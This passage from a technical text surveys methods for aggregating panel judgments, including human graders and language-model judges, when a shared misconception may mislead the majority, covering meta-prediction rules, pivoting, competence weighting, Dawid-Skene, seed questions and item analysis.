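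Zhang and colleagues proved that the rule finds the right answer in a large group if, on that question, people who are right also tend to predict others better. The proof adds little to the claim itself, because if the people who are right predict better, the camp that predicts better must be right. Nobody can check that condition on a single question without already knowing the answer, so the case for the rule depends on how often the condition holds in practice.

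To find out, they reanalysed the data from *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*. In one set, 89 people judged whether the largest city in each American state is its capital, which is true of only 17 states. The other set was the 500 school science statements. On the capitals, the majority was wrong 24 times and the new rule twice. On the science statements, the majority made 114 errors and the new rule 79.

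The analysis also tested the claim person by person, controlling for each statement's difficulty and each person's overall accuracy. On the capitals, each extra percentage point of accuracy in a person's meta-prediction was associated with a 0.81-point higher chance of a correct answer. The difference was 1.02 points for the 17 states where the largest city is the capital and 0.57 points for the other 33, where confidence had no detectable relation to accuracy.

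The analysis showed that a person who predicts the others unusually well on one statement is more likely to be right about that statement. Because it removed each person's overall accuracy, it did not test whether some people are generally better at both tasks. A developer should therefore be wary of using these results to pick a few "good predictors" and trust them on everything.

The link also weakened as the science became harder, from 0.85 points on the easiest of five levels to 0.48 and 0.57 on the two hardest. The curse of knowledge could explain this, if knowledgeable people find it harder to imagine what others don't know about an advanced topic. Guessing could also explain it, since a person who is right by luck has no special insight into how others will answer.

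The link fails on some questions, which averages like these don't show. People who predicted the others better also gave more accurate probabilities on 45 of the 50 capitals and 94 of the 100 easiest school science statements. At the two hardest levels, this was true of only 70 and 72 statements out of 100, so on more than a quarter of these statements the better predictors were less accurate or no more accurate than the rest.

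In a further experiment, about 800 people judged the capitals, received a hint about each one and then revised their answers. Some learned what most of an earlier group had thought, some learned which side had been more confident, and others learned which side had better predicted the average of other people's estimates. People improved most with the last kind of hint. A fourth group received the same recommendations but believed they came from coin tosses, and it improved less. People therefore seem to treat predicting others well as a sign of knowledge, and did not simply follow any recommendation. *Meta-Predictions Enhance Social Learning*, a 2025 preprint from the same project, reports the advantage in two preregistered experiments.

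### Moving the average away from what everyone knows

Other methods use meta-predictions to correct the panel's average. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll address the problem that an average counts common information once for every person who has it. Their remedy, *pivoting*, comes from Palley's 2016 doctoral dissertation, *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*.

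In one of their experiments, people estimated how many heads would come up in 100 flips of a biased coin. Everyone first saw the same sample of flips, and in some versions each person also saw a sample of their own.

Suppose a coin lands heads 40% of the time, but a sample that everyone sees shows 80% heads. Each person also sees a private sample of the same size, and the private samples average 40% heads. People give both samples equal weight, so their estimates average 60%. They expect other people's private samples to resemble their own best estimate, so their guesses about others' estimates average 70%. These guesses are closer to the misleading shared sample than the estimates are, and the difference shows whether the average estimate is too high or too low.

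*Minimal pivoting* moves the average away from the guesses by the size of that difference. If *x̄* is the average estimate and *z̄* is the average guess about the others, the corrected estimate is

$$\bar{x}+(\bar{x}-\bar{z})=2\bar{x}-\bar{z}$$

In the example, this gives 2 × 0.60 − 0.70 = 0.50, which is closer to the true 0.40 but still too high. The ideal correction multiplies the difference by 1/(*pw*), where *p* is the share of people with private evidence and *w* is the weight they give it. Here everyone has private evidence and gives it half the weight, so the multiplier is two and the result is exactly 0.40. A developer would not normally know *p* or *w*. But neither can exceed one, so the multiplier should be at least one, and minimal pivoting uses exactly one.

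Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposed always using a multiplier of two, which gives 3*x̄* − 2*z̄*. In a large panel of ideal judges, this is the largest fixed multiplier that never does worse on average than the simple average. In the least favourable case, the right multiplier is one, and a multiplier of two overshoots the truth by as much as the simple average falls short of it.

In Rilling's reanalysis of 12 experiments, neutral pivoting had the lowest error of seven methods in eight experiments. He also used the known answers to calculate which multiplier would have worked best. It was above 2 in nine experiments and above 5 in six experiments, so real panels may need a much stronger correction than minimal pivoting provides. But seven of the experiments used questions with yes-or-no outcomes, on which the right probability is always 0% or 100%. A large multiplier can help on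 such questions because averages are usually too cautious, rather than because it measures the shared information well.

Palley and Soll also found that minimal pivoting tended to work best for coins that came up heads about half the time, and less well for coins that nearly always landed on the same side.

### Giving some people more weight

Pivoting treats everyone alike. *Meta-probability weighting*, the method that Martinie and colleagues tested on the science statements, gives more weight to people whose own probability differs from the average they expect. If *x*<sub>i</sub> is a person's probability and *z*<sub>i</sub> is that person's guess about the others, the panel's verdict is

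$$\frac{\sum_i |x_i-z_i|\,x_i}{\sum_i |x_i-z_i|}$$

The reasoning is that people with nothing to add to common knowledge expect others to agree with them, while people with strong private evidence expect to differ. If everyone in the six-person example above gives the average figures for their camp, the two who lean towards "false" say 25% and expect 55%, a gap of 30 points. The other four must then average 77.5%, and they expect 75%, a gap of 2.5 points. Each of the first two therefore counts twelve times as much as each of the other four, and the verdict is 32.5%.

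The weights depend on how much people think their judgments differ from everyone else's, and the method doesn't check whether they are right about that difference. A crank who is sure that a well-known fact is false, and knows that few people agree, therefore gets a large weight. The method gives almost no weight to an expert with a severe curse of knowledge, and if she puts the probability at 10% and assumes that everyone else does too, her weight is zero. Martinie and colleagues claim only that experts will receive more weight on average, not that the method improves the verdict on every question.

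On the science statements, the method scored 6.6 points more than the simple average and 4.2 more than minimal pivoting, on a scale from 0 to 100 where always saying 50% earns 75. This was after a further step that moves the method's probabilities away from 50%, so that 60% becomes about 73%. Minimal pivoting still trailed by 3.2 points when the researchers gave it the same kind of adjustment and tuned its strength using the other questions, so the extra step does not explain the advantage. The method beat the simple average by about nine points on the hardest level, but on the easiest level it did not significantly beat an average with the same adjustment.

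Palley and Satopää (2023), in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, instead used the accuracy of the guesses about others. To compute their *knowledge-weighted average*, they look for weights that make the weighted average of these guesses match the panel's actual average, then apply the same weights to the members' own estimates.

The coin example shows why this can work. An ideal person's guess about the others combines the shared sample and that person's own estimate, in the same proportions as the panel's average combines the shared sample and the truth:

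$$z_i=(1-w)s+w\,x_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar{x}=(1-w)s+w\,\theta$$

Here *s* is the figure from the shared sample and *θ* is the true figure. Any weighting that makes the guesses average exactly *x̄* also makes the estimates average exactly *θ*. In the six-person panel, giving the two doubters together three quarters of the weight makes the guesses average 60% and the estimates average 38%. The published method estimates its weights from noisy answers, so it does not always reach an exact match.

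In an example from *Knowledge-Weighted Estimate*, the documentation for the metaggR software that performs the calculation, six judges' estimates average 230 and their guesses about the others' estimates average 146. Minimal pivoting gives 314 and knowledge weighting gives 329. Adding a seventh judge who estimates 1,000 and expects the others to average 400 raises the knowledge-weighted figure to 630. The software warns about such influential judges and can remove them, which returns the figure to 329.

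Removing influential judges could be a mistake when the panel shares a misconception, because the few people who know the answer may also look like outliers. Zhang and colleagues found that standard knowledge weighting made three errors on the 50 capitals, while the version that removes influential judges made 15.

### Counting guesses that are too high

The *surprising-overshoot* method uses the same guesses but only counts how many are too high. Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, noticed that the two equations above have a simple consequence. An ideal person's guess about the others exceeds the panel's average exactly when that person's own estimate exceeds the truth. An analyst cannot see how many estimates exceed the truth, but can count how many guesses exceed the average. If that share is *p*<sub>z</sub>, the method's answer is

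$$\hat{\theta}=Q(1-p_z)$$

where *Q*(*q*) is the lowest estimate that at least a share *q* of the panel does not exceed. In the six-person panel, four guesses are above the actual average of 60%. The method therefore picks the estimate that four people's estimates exceed, which is 25%.

The method's answer is always an estimate that somebody on the panel gave, so it cannot fall outside the panel's range of estimates, as pivoting's can. The method needs enough people for the count to be reliable. When Peker drew random panels of different sizes from the coin data, it had the lowest error of the methods he compared on panels of more than 30 people. With panels of 100, its error was between 22% and 44% lower than that of the simple average (a 95% interval). With panels of 10, the interval ran from 28% higher to 19% lower. Its advantage over minimal pivoting was not statistically significant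 at any panel size.

### How the methods compare on a shared misconception

Peker warns that his own method and its rivals may correct too little when most estimates cluster around a wrong value. A worked example shows when this happens. Imagine a false statement and a large panel in which 90% of people put its probability at 90% and expect an average of 88%. The other 10% put it at 10% and expect 80%. The actual average is 82%. The table gives each method's probability that the statement is true, for this panel and for the six-person panel, using an exact match for knowledge weighting:

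| Method | Six people, four wrong | Large panel, 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 60% | 82% |
| Minimal pivoting | 52% | 77% |
| Neutral pivoting | 43% | 72% |
| Knowledge weighting | 38% | 30% |
| Meta-probability weighting | 33% | 26% |
| Surprising overshoot | 25% | 10% |
| Better-predicting camp | 25% | 10% |

Neither form of pivoting comes close to overturning the large majority's verdict. The other methods overturn it, but only because the guesses in the example are so precise. If the people in the majority expected an average of 80% instead of 88%, meta-probability weighting would give 55%. If just one of them guessed below 82%, the surprising-overshoot answer would rise from 10% to 90%.

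The state capitals were easier to correct than this. On the 33 misleading ones, the average probability was often close to 50%, so a small correction could change the verdict. Zhang and colleagues' comparison gives these numbers of wrong verdicts:

| Method | Capitals (50) | School science (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 24 | 114 |
| Maximum-confidence rule | 11 | 90 |
| Minimal pivoting | 5 | 103 |
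| Surprisingly popular rule | 7 | 81 |
| Knowledge weighting | 3 | 98 |
| Better-predicting camp | 2 | 79 |

The conference paper's text swaps the capitals figures for minimal pivoting and the surprisingly popular rule, but the separate counts for the two types of state add up to the figures shown here. On the science statements, the new rule and the surprisingly popular rule differ by only two verdicts in 500, so accuracy gives no good reason to prefer either.

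These results are less independent than the number of publications suggests, because the studies reused data. Martinie's group, Peker, Rilling, and Zhang's group all used the same science statements, answered by the same online workers. Peker and Zhang's group also used the same data on capitals, and Peker and Rilling used the same coin data. Agreement among the publications on the science statements shows that several methods extract something useful from one set of answers. It is much weaker evidence that the methods would work with specialists.

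### Predicting the crowd by sharing its mistake

A person can also predict the panel well by being typical of it. Suppose people assume others think as they do, and everyone expects 60% of the panel to share their answer. If 70% of the panel gives the wrong answer, the majority's prediction is off by 10 points. The minority expects only 40% to give that answer, so its prediction is off by 30. The majority therefore looks better informed, and it would look the same if its answer were right. The same is true for any shared figure between 50% and 100%. The surprisingly popular rule also keeps the majority's answer in this case.

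This matters for specialists, because the dermatologists' predictions in the 2017 experiments closely followed their own diagnoses. A positive link between accuracy and good predictions also proves little on easy questions. If most people are right, those who assume that others agree with them will both answer correctly and predict the panel's answers well. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) scores forecasters against one another to decide whose forecasts deserve more weight when there is no record of past accuracy. The same doubt applies to this method, because a score based only on other people's answers can reward a shared mistake.

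Questions that most people get wrong can separate the two explanations. If people predict others well only because they are typical, the better-predicting camp should be wrong whenever the majority is. This didn't happen on the state capital questions. All 24 of the majority's errors concerned states where the largest city is not the capital, and Zhang and colleagues' rule got at least 22 of those 24 right. People who knew the capital apparently also knew that a famous city would mislead others. A test on expert-level questions would also need questions that most people get wrong, ideally each matched with one that a similar-sized majority gets right, so that typical people have no advantage overall.

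Coin experiments offer more control because researchers decide what everybody sees. They can make the shared sample misleading and check whether the method moves away from it. In Peker's analysis of 48 coins, the gap between the share of guesses above the average and the share of estimates above it usually pointed in the right direction and grew as the shared sample became more misleading.

One version of the coin experiment comes closer to a panel on which a few specialists have all learned the same fact. Some people saw an extra sample, but it was the same sample for all of them. Rilling's figures show the typical error in percentage points for each version:

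| Who saw extra flips | Simple average | Minimal pivoting | Knowledge weighting | Surprising overshoot | Neutral pivoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, each a different sample | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Some people, each a different sample | 12.8 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Some people, all the same sample | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.5 |

When the informed people shared one sample, the methods reduced the error by only 7% to 13%, and none of the reductions was statistically significant. That version used only 24 coins, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. But a small shared sample can mislead everyone who sees it, and the methods have no second source to check it against.

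Predicting others well also doesn't mark the experts in the case of the discredited treatment. The doctors who still believe in it expect 15% of the panel to agree with them, while their colleagues expect 10%. The actual share is 30%, so the doctors who are wrong predict better. Because they hold the belief themselves, they know it survives, which helps them predict the vote whether or not the belief is true.

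## Weighting graders by competence estimated from their answers

Predictions of the vote did not help with the discredited treatment, because the doctors who were wrong about it predicted the vote better than their colleagues did. A developer could instead look at how each grader does on other questions, and give more weight to any grader who is right far more often than the rest, even when that grader disagrees with the majority.

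### The best weights for independent graders

Suppose that graders err independently on questions with two options, and that neither option is more likely at the outset. By Bayes' rule, a vote from a grader who is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the most accurate method is a weighted vote in which each grader counts for

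$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). A *competence weight* is a weight that depends on a grader's estimated accuracy.

A grader who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. It therefore takes eight of the weaker graders to outvote the stronger one. If votes counted in proportion to accuracy, two would be enough. A grader who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so a "yes" from that grader counts as evidence for "no".

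If the eight weaker graders reached their answer independently, their votes together give odds of about 26 to 1 for it, against the expert's 19 to 1. They then have a 57% chance of being right. But if all eight are repeating one belief from the same textbook, and such beliefs are right 60% of the time, their votes carry no more evidence than one vote. The odds for their answer fall to 1.5 to 1, and the expert has a 93% chance of being right.

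Most real groups fall between these two cases. A common approximation in survey statistics treats *n* people whose errors have a correlation of ρ as equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent people. Eight graders count as 1.8 with a correlation of 0.5 and as 3.3 with a correlation of 0.2, which is too few in either case to outvote the expert.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both what a community believes and how well each member knows those beliefs, using only how often people's answers agree. For example, an anthropologist can ask villagers which diseases are contagious without knowing beforehand what the community believes or which villagers know those beliefs best. This approach became known as *cultural consensus theory*.

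They define a person's competence *D* as the probability of knowing the answer to a question, and assume that people who don't know it guess. On a true-or-false question, a person is then right with probability (1 + *D*)/2. If two people answer independently, they give the same answer with probability

$$M_{ij}=\frac{1+D_iD_j}{2}$$

Doubling the rate at which two graders agree and subtracting one gives the product of their competences. Finding each grader's competence requires at least three graders. Suppose that A and B agree on 86% of the questions, A and C on 72.5%, and B and C on 70%. The three products are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. The square of A's competence is 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so A's competence is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C. Each competence determines a log-odds weight for that grader's vote, and the weighted votes determine the answers.

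Romney and colleagues tried this method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores. In two university exams, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.89. The method recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers, and 37 with only four students, two strong and two weak.

The method got one question wrong, which asked whether Burton was the last name of the star of *Spartacus*. The star was Kirk Douglas, but most students answered "true". The method's probabilities for the 40 questions were all close to 0 or 1, so it gave the wrong answer a probability close to 1. The high correlations are also less impressive than they look, because when the majority is right on nearly every question, agreeing with other people is almost the same as being right.

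This is hardly a fault when an anthropologist asks what a community believes about contagion, because the shared belief is the correct answer even if a doctor would disagree with it. It becomes a problem in a subject like organic chemistry, where a shared belief can be wrong.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed a similar problem in medical records, where several observers report on a patient and nobody knows the true state. Their model gives each observer a table of error rates, such as how often the observer reports "benign" when the truth is malignant. The calculation runs as follows:

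1. Give every possible answer a provisional probability, usually its share of the vote.
2. Estimate each grader's error rates by comparing that grader's answers with the provisional ones.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In the notation of *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), slightly simplified, step 3 is

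$$P(y_i=k)\;\propto\;\pi_k\prod_m \theta_m(z_{im}\mid k)$$

Here *π*<sub>k</sub> is how common answer *k* is in the whole set, *z*<sub>im</sub> is what grader *m* answered on question *i*, and *θ*<sub>m</sub> is the estimated probability of that response when *k* is correct. With two options and one accuracy per grader, this becomes the log-odds vote.

The Dawid-Skene model can be much more accurate than a majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of five expert and seven mediocre annotators. With three labels per item, the model recovered 88.7% of the correct labels, compared with 85.4% for the majority vote. In another simulation, where annotators' errors depended on the true category, the gap grew to almost nine percentage points because the model could estimate which mistakes each annotator tended to make.

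Those gains depend on assumptions that *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) sets out. Three informative graders are enough to determine everyone's error rates, if their answers are independent given the correct answer. Even then, two explanations fit every data set equally well, because graders who are 70% accurate under one answer key are 30% accurate under the opposite key. The analyst has to choose between these explanations in advance, normally by assuming that graders are right more often than wrong.

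### How agreement passes for competence

Suppose five graders judge ten two-option questions. Two are experts and get everything right. The other three share a misconception that leads them to answer six questions wrong, and they get the other four right. The majority is therefore wrong on those six questions, by three votes to two. Scoring the graders against the majority would give the experts an accuracy of 40% and the other three 100%. The true figures are 100% for the experts and 40% for the others.

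The Dawid-Skene procedure makes this worse with each round. The table follows a simple version, with one accuracy per grader and both options equally likely at the outset:

| Round | Experts' estimated accuracy | Other graders' estimated accuracy | Probability given to the wrong answer on the six questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 60% |
| 1 | 64% | 76% | 91% |
| 2 | 45% | 94% | 99.98% |

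By the second round, the two experts' weights are slightly negative, so their votes count against their own answers. A better algorithm would not help, because the graders would have given the same answers if the other three had been right throughout and the experts had been misled.

Newer methods also estimate competence from agreement with other graders. *WISE* (2025), which applies the model to groups of language models, describes the weighting's preference for members whose answers consistently match the majority as an advantage. *The interval consensus model*, designed for answers given as ranges, estimates expertise by comparing a person's answers with everyone else's.

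Asking graders to rate one another can reproduce the problem. In *Towards Group Learning* (2022), judges estimate each expert's competence by how often they expect to agree with that expert. If errors are independent, a judge who is right on 40% of two-option questions will agree with a 95% accurate expert on 41% of them and with a 40% accurate expert on 52%, and so will rate the worse expert higher.

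Romney and colleagues test whether their model fits by using factor analysis to see whether a single quantity, competence, can explain who agrees with whom. If so, the main factor should be several times as large as the next one and positive for everybody. In Guatemala, people's answers about which diseases are contagious passed this test. Their answers about which diseases need "hot" or "cold" medicines failed it, with two factors of similar size and negative values for 11 of the 23 people.

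The check would also flag the ten-question example, where the experts and the other graders agree on only 40% of the questions. The main factor there is just 1.8 times as large as the next and has opposite signs for the two groups. But if the misconception affected only two of the ten questions, the example would pass. The two groups would agree on 80% of the questions, and the main factor would be positive for everyone and 4.3 times as large as the next, yet the wrong answer would still win on both affected questions. The students' general-knowledge answers also passed comfortably, with a ratio above five, despite the *Spartacus* question.

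Estimated weights can still recover an informed minority's correct answers if its members have been more accurate than the other graders on other questions. Suppose two experts get 95% of ordinary questions right and three other graders get 70%. The three also share a misconception that affects a further group of misleading questions, which the experts get right. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the provisional key is right on all the ordinary questions and wrong on all the misleading ones.

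If misleading questions make up 10% of the set, the experts appear to be 85.5% accurate and the others 73%. The experts' combined weight is 3.55, compared with 2.98 for the other three, so the next round corrects the misconception. If misleading questions make up 20%, all five graders appear to be 76% accurate, so the misconception wins by three votes to two. The misconception starts to win when misleading questions exceed about 13% of the set.

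The method also works only if there are enough experts. When 10% of questions are misleading, weights based on true accuracy give a lone expert 3.06 and nine of the other graders a combined 4.79. The nine would outvote the expert on every misleading question, because the formula counts their shared belief nine times.

Allowing questions to differ in difficulty does not solve this. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* presents a model called GLAD, in which a grader of ability *α* answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−αβ</sup>), where a higher *β* means an easier question. If every grader has positive ability, then on any given question either all of them are more likely to be right than wrong or none are. So no value of *β* can describe a question that experts usually get right and most other competent graders get wrong.

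Romney and colleagues acknowledge that their method "lacks robustness" when informants "know" incorrect answers, and they advise against relying heavily on its answer to any particular question.

### Linked errors and separate belief groups

One way to avoid counting a shared belief many times is to estimate which graders tend to err together. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) does this with an Ising model, which has a term for each pair of judges that makes them more or less likely to vote alike. If these links are the same whichever answer is correct, the best verdict is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for duplication. Otherwise, the verdict also depends on which pairs of judges voted together.

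Their smallest example has three judges, two of whom usually vote alike. For one pattern of votes, a method that has each judge's exact error rates but assumes they err independently gives one answer a 97% probability, when its true probability is 4%. The example is artificial, since the two similar judges are wrong most of the time. It proves that ignoring the correlation between judges can reverse a verdict, but not how often this happens.

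Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that a larger panel may not help even if each judge is right more often than not. In their model, judges agree strongly when the correct answer is "yes", usually on "yes" but sometimes on "no". A method that assumes independence treats strong agreement on "no" as overwhelming evidence for "no". An analyst who knew the pattern would conclude "yes", because judges never agree so strongly when the correct answer is "no". In an ordinary set of questions, the strength of agreement does not reveal the correct answer if graders can agree just as strongly on a wrong "yes" as on a right one.

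The researchers then used six language models as judges in three tasks: deciding whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is accurate. They fitted every model without an answer key and measured its accuracy afterwards:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Same links for both answers | Links depend on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
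| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Allowing for shared errors therefore improved on the weighted vote by up to seven or eight percentage points. This is encouraging, but none of the tasks requires expert knowledge, and the "correct" label for a toxic comment was the majority opinion of human annotators. The overall figures also don't measure how well the models did on the items that most judges got wrong.

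This kind of model can also miss a shared misconception. It can detect that two graders make the same mistakes only if it first identifies their answers as mistakes. In the ten-question example, the three misled graders soon appear to make almost no errors, so there is little sign of shared errors to discount. Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend checking such models on a small set of items with known labels.

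Another remedy drops the assumption that all graders share one answer key. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) extended the consensus model to allow several groups of people, each with its own shared answers. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) describes the result as multiple "ground truths", which makes sense for subjects such as leadership, where opinion defines the right answer.

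On a factual question, at most one group can be right, and the model can't identify which. But for the ten questions above, it should still find two groups whose answers match on four questions and differ on six. A developer could then ask a specialist to settle one or two of the six. If all six disagreements come from the same misconception, the specialist's answers would show which group to trust on the rest.

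### Seed questions and Cooke's classical model

Establishing the correct answers to a few questions independently lets the developer measure graders against the truth rather than against one another. With *seed questions*, the developer does this from the start by mixing in questions with known answers and weighting each grader by performance on them.

Seed questions can also anchor the Dawid-Skene model. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of labelled audio-visual clips, fixed the answers for a trusted subset of clips and started the calculation from each annotator's errors on that subset. Each clip in the subset had five independent annotations. If the trusted answers come only from such annotations, they will include any mistake that all the annotators share.

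Roger Cooke's *classical model* is the best-developed use of seed questions with specialists. Experts estimate uncertain quantities, and the analyst already knows the true values of some of them. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the analyst knows 20 of the true values, a well-calibrated expert should have about one fall below the low value, one above the high value, and nine between each of these and the median.

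*Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* defines an expert's calibration score as a p-value, which is low if an accurate expert would be unlikely to produce the same results. If five of 20 true values fell below the expert's ranges, five above and five in each half, the score would be about 0.0001. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't succeed by being vague. Neither score rewards agreement with the other experts, so an expert who disagrees with everyone can still receive the largest weight.

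Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 professional applications of the model from 2006 to March 2015 were statistically accurate on these tests, which leaves plenty of room for weighting to help. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that performance-based weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies.

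That comparison favours the performance weights because it tests them on the same seed questions used to set them. A fairer test would use the quantities the studies were meant to estimate, but their true values rarely become known. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights with some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Cooke writes in Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* that this work demonstrated the model's validity on questions not used to set the weights.

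*Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* describes in more detail one study in which experts judged whether two invasive fish could establish themselves in Lake Erie. The performance-weighted estimates did somewhat worse on questions that had not been used to set the weights, but still did better than equal weighting. These results support weighting specialists by tested accuracy, although Cooke is evaluating his own model in much of this work. They also concern average performance, not cases where most experts held the same false belief.

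When graders share a misconception, the choice of seed questions matters more than the formula. If the developer in the ten-question example took her seed questions from the four that everyone gets right, all five graders would score 100% and receive equal weights, so the three misled graders would outvote the other two. The perfect scores would also seem to prove that her graders were reliable. If she took the seed questions from the other six, the three misled graders would score zero.

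A simple example shows roughly how many seed questions must involve the misconception for the experts to outweigh the other graders. Suppose there are 20 seed questions, the experts answer them all correctly, and the other graders miss only those that involve the misconception. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each grader's record prevents a perfect score from getting an infinite weight. Two experts then outweigh three misled graders on the misleading questions if at least two of the 20 seed questions involve the misconception. For three experts to outweigh 17 misled graders, at least eight must involve it.

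A developer who doesn't know what the misconception is can't choose seed questions that test for it. If the seed questions were drawn at random from the same source as the real ones, the misconception would come up about as often in both, but someone would have to establish the answers to expert-level questions. Developers will be tempted to use questions whose answers are easy to look up, which are the least likely to expose a mistake that a whole panel has missed.

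In *Leveraging metacognitive ability to improve crowd accuracy via impossible questions* (2021), Bennett and Steyvers proposed a way to measure expertise without an answer key. They let people choose which questions to answer and included some that have no correct answer. They counted skipping the impossible questions as a sign of expertise, because it shows an ability to recognise the limits of one's own knowledge.

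Such self-knowledge may be valuable. *Making a Wiser Crowd* found that crowds were more accurate when people chose which questions to answer than when they had to answer them all. But people who hold a misconception usually don't realize they lack knowledge, as Koriat found with his consensually wrong questions. A grader could decline to name the capital of an invented country and still be sure that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

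## Response records that reveal questions most people get wrong

A panel's answers can be used to evaluate the questions as well as to weight graders by competence. Examiners evaluate test questions this way through *item analysis*, which compares the people who chose each option on a question, or *item*. They mostly use it to find mistakes in the *answer key*, the list of answers treated as correct. A developer can also use it to find questions where a panel's most common answer may be wrong.

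### Difficulty and discrimination

An item's *difficulty* is the share of people who give the keyed answer, so a high difficulty means an easy question. Difficulty alone doesn't explain why people miss a question. They may not know the subject, they may share a misconception, or their answer may be right and the key wrong.

To separate these cases, examiners check whether strong respondents give the keyed answer more often than weak ones. They rank everyone by total score and compare the top and bottom groups, often the highest and lowest 27%. The *discrimination index* is the share of the top group that gives the keyed answer, minus the share of the bottom group that does. It runs from −1 to +1.

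Suppose that 200 people take a test, so that each group has 54 members. On one question the key is correct, but many people hold a misconception that leads them to option B. On another question the key is wrong, and B is the right answer. In both cases the key says A:

| Option | Misconception: top group | Misconception: bottom group | Wrong key: top group | Wrong key: bottom group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
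| A (keyed) | 30 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| B | 18 | 35 | 40 | 14 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 2 | 9 |

Both questions look hard, since only 32% of the two groups combined give the keyed answer to the misconception question and 26% to the question with the wrong key. But the discrimination index is 30/54 − 5/54 = 0.46 for the misconception question and 8/54 − 20/54 = −0.22 for the other. A negative index means people who do well on the whole test are less likely to give the keyed answer than people who do badly, which is a good reason to check the key.

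Examiners can calculate the same difference for each distractor. On the misconception question, B has an index of −0.31, so it attracts mainly weak respondents. On the question with the wrong key, B has an index of +0.48, which suggests that B should have been the keyed answer.

This comparison can help even without an answer key. B is the most common answer to both questions, with 49% and 50% of the votes, so a developer who saw only the votes would accept it both times. With a reliable ranking of the graders, she would also see that the strong ones favour B on one question and avoid it on the other.

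The discrimination index ignores everyone in the middle of the ranking. The *item-total correlation* uses the whole group. It is the ordinary correlation between people's marks on one question, 1 or 0, and their total scores, and it can be written as

$$r=\frac{M_1-M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here *M*₁ is the average total score of people who give the keyed answer, *M*₀ is the average for everyone else, *s* is the standard deviation of the total scores and *p* is the question's difficulty. If 40% of people give the keyed answer, and they average 7 marks more than the others on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the correlation is 0.7 × √0.24 = 0.34. Examiners usually leave the question out of the total, because otherwise the question correlates partly with itself.

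The correlation is harder to interpret on very difficult questions. A gap of one standard deviation between the two averages gives a correlation of 0.50 when half the group answers correctly, but only 0.22 when 5% do. A low positive value on an expert-level question may therefore be no cause for concern, but a negative value deserves attention.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* why answers to sound questions should be positively correlated. They assume that performance on the whole test depends on a single ability, and that among people of equal ability, answers to different questions are independent. People with more of this ability are then more likely to answer each question correctly, so those who get one question right tend to get the others right too. A negative correlation means that one of the assumptions is false,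 but doesn't show which.

### When discrimination misleads

A misconception most threatens the assumption that a stronger person is always more likely to be right. Suppose a question has four options and a correct answer key. Beginners guess, and 25% are right. People with some training apply a simplified rule that fails in this case, and only 10% are right. Experts know the exception, and 80% are right.

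If the panel consists of beginners and people with some training, the trained people form the top group. The correct answer then has an index of 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, so the developer would suspect that the key is wrong even though it is correct. If the panel consists of trained people and experts, the index is +0.70. The developer in the opening example has moderately qualified graders, so her top group could easily hold the misconception.

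The ranking can also be wrong if the developer has no answer key and scores the graders against the majority's answers, as some methods for estimating competence do. In the earlier panel, experts get 95% of ordinary questions right, and other graders get 70% right but share a misconception. We again assume that the majority is right on every ordinary question and wrong on every misleading one.

If 15% of the questions are misleading, the experts agree with the majority on 81% of all questions and the others on 75%. The experts still rank highest, so the wrong answers have negative discrimination and the developer gets a warning. At that share, competence weights would already fail in the panel of two experts and three other graders, but discrimination only requires that the experts rank above the others.

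If 25% of the questions are misleading, the experts agree with the majority on 71% of all questions, and the other graders agree with it on 78%. The experts now form the bottom group, so holding the misconception looks like a sign of a strong grader. An official answer key can have the same effect if its author holds the misconception and includes enough questions that test it.

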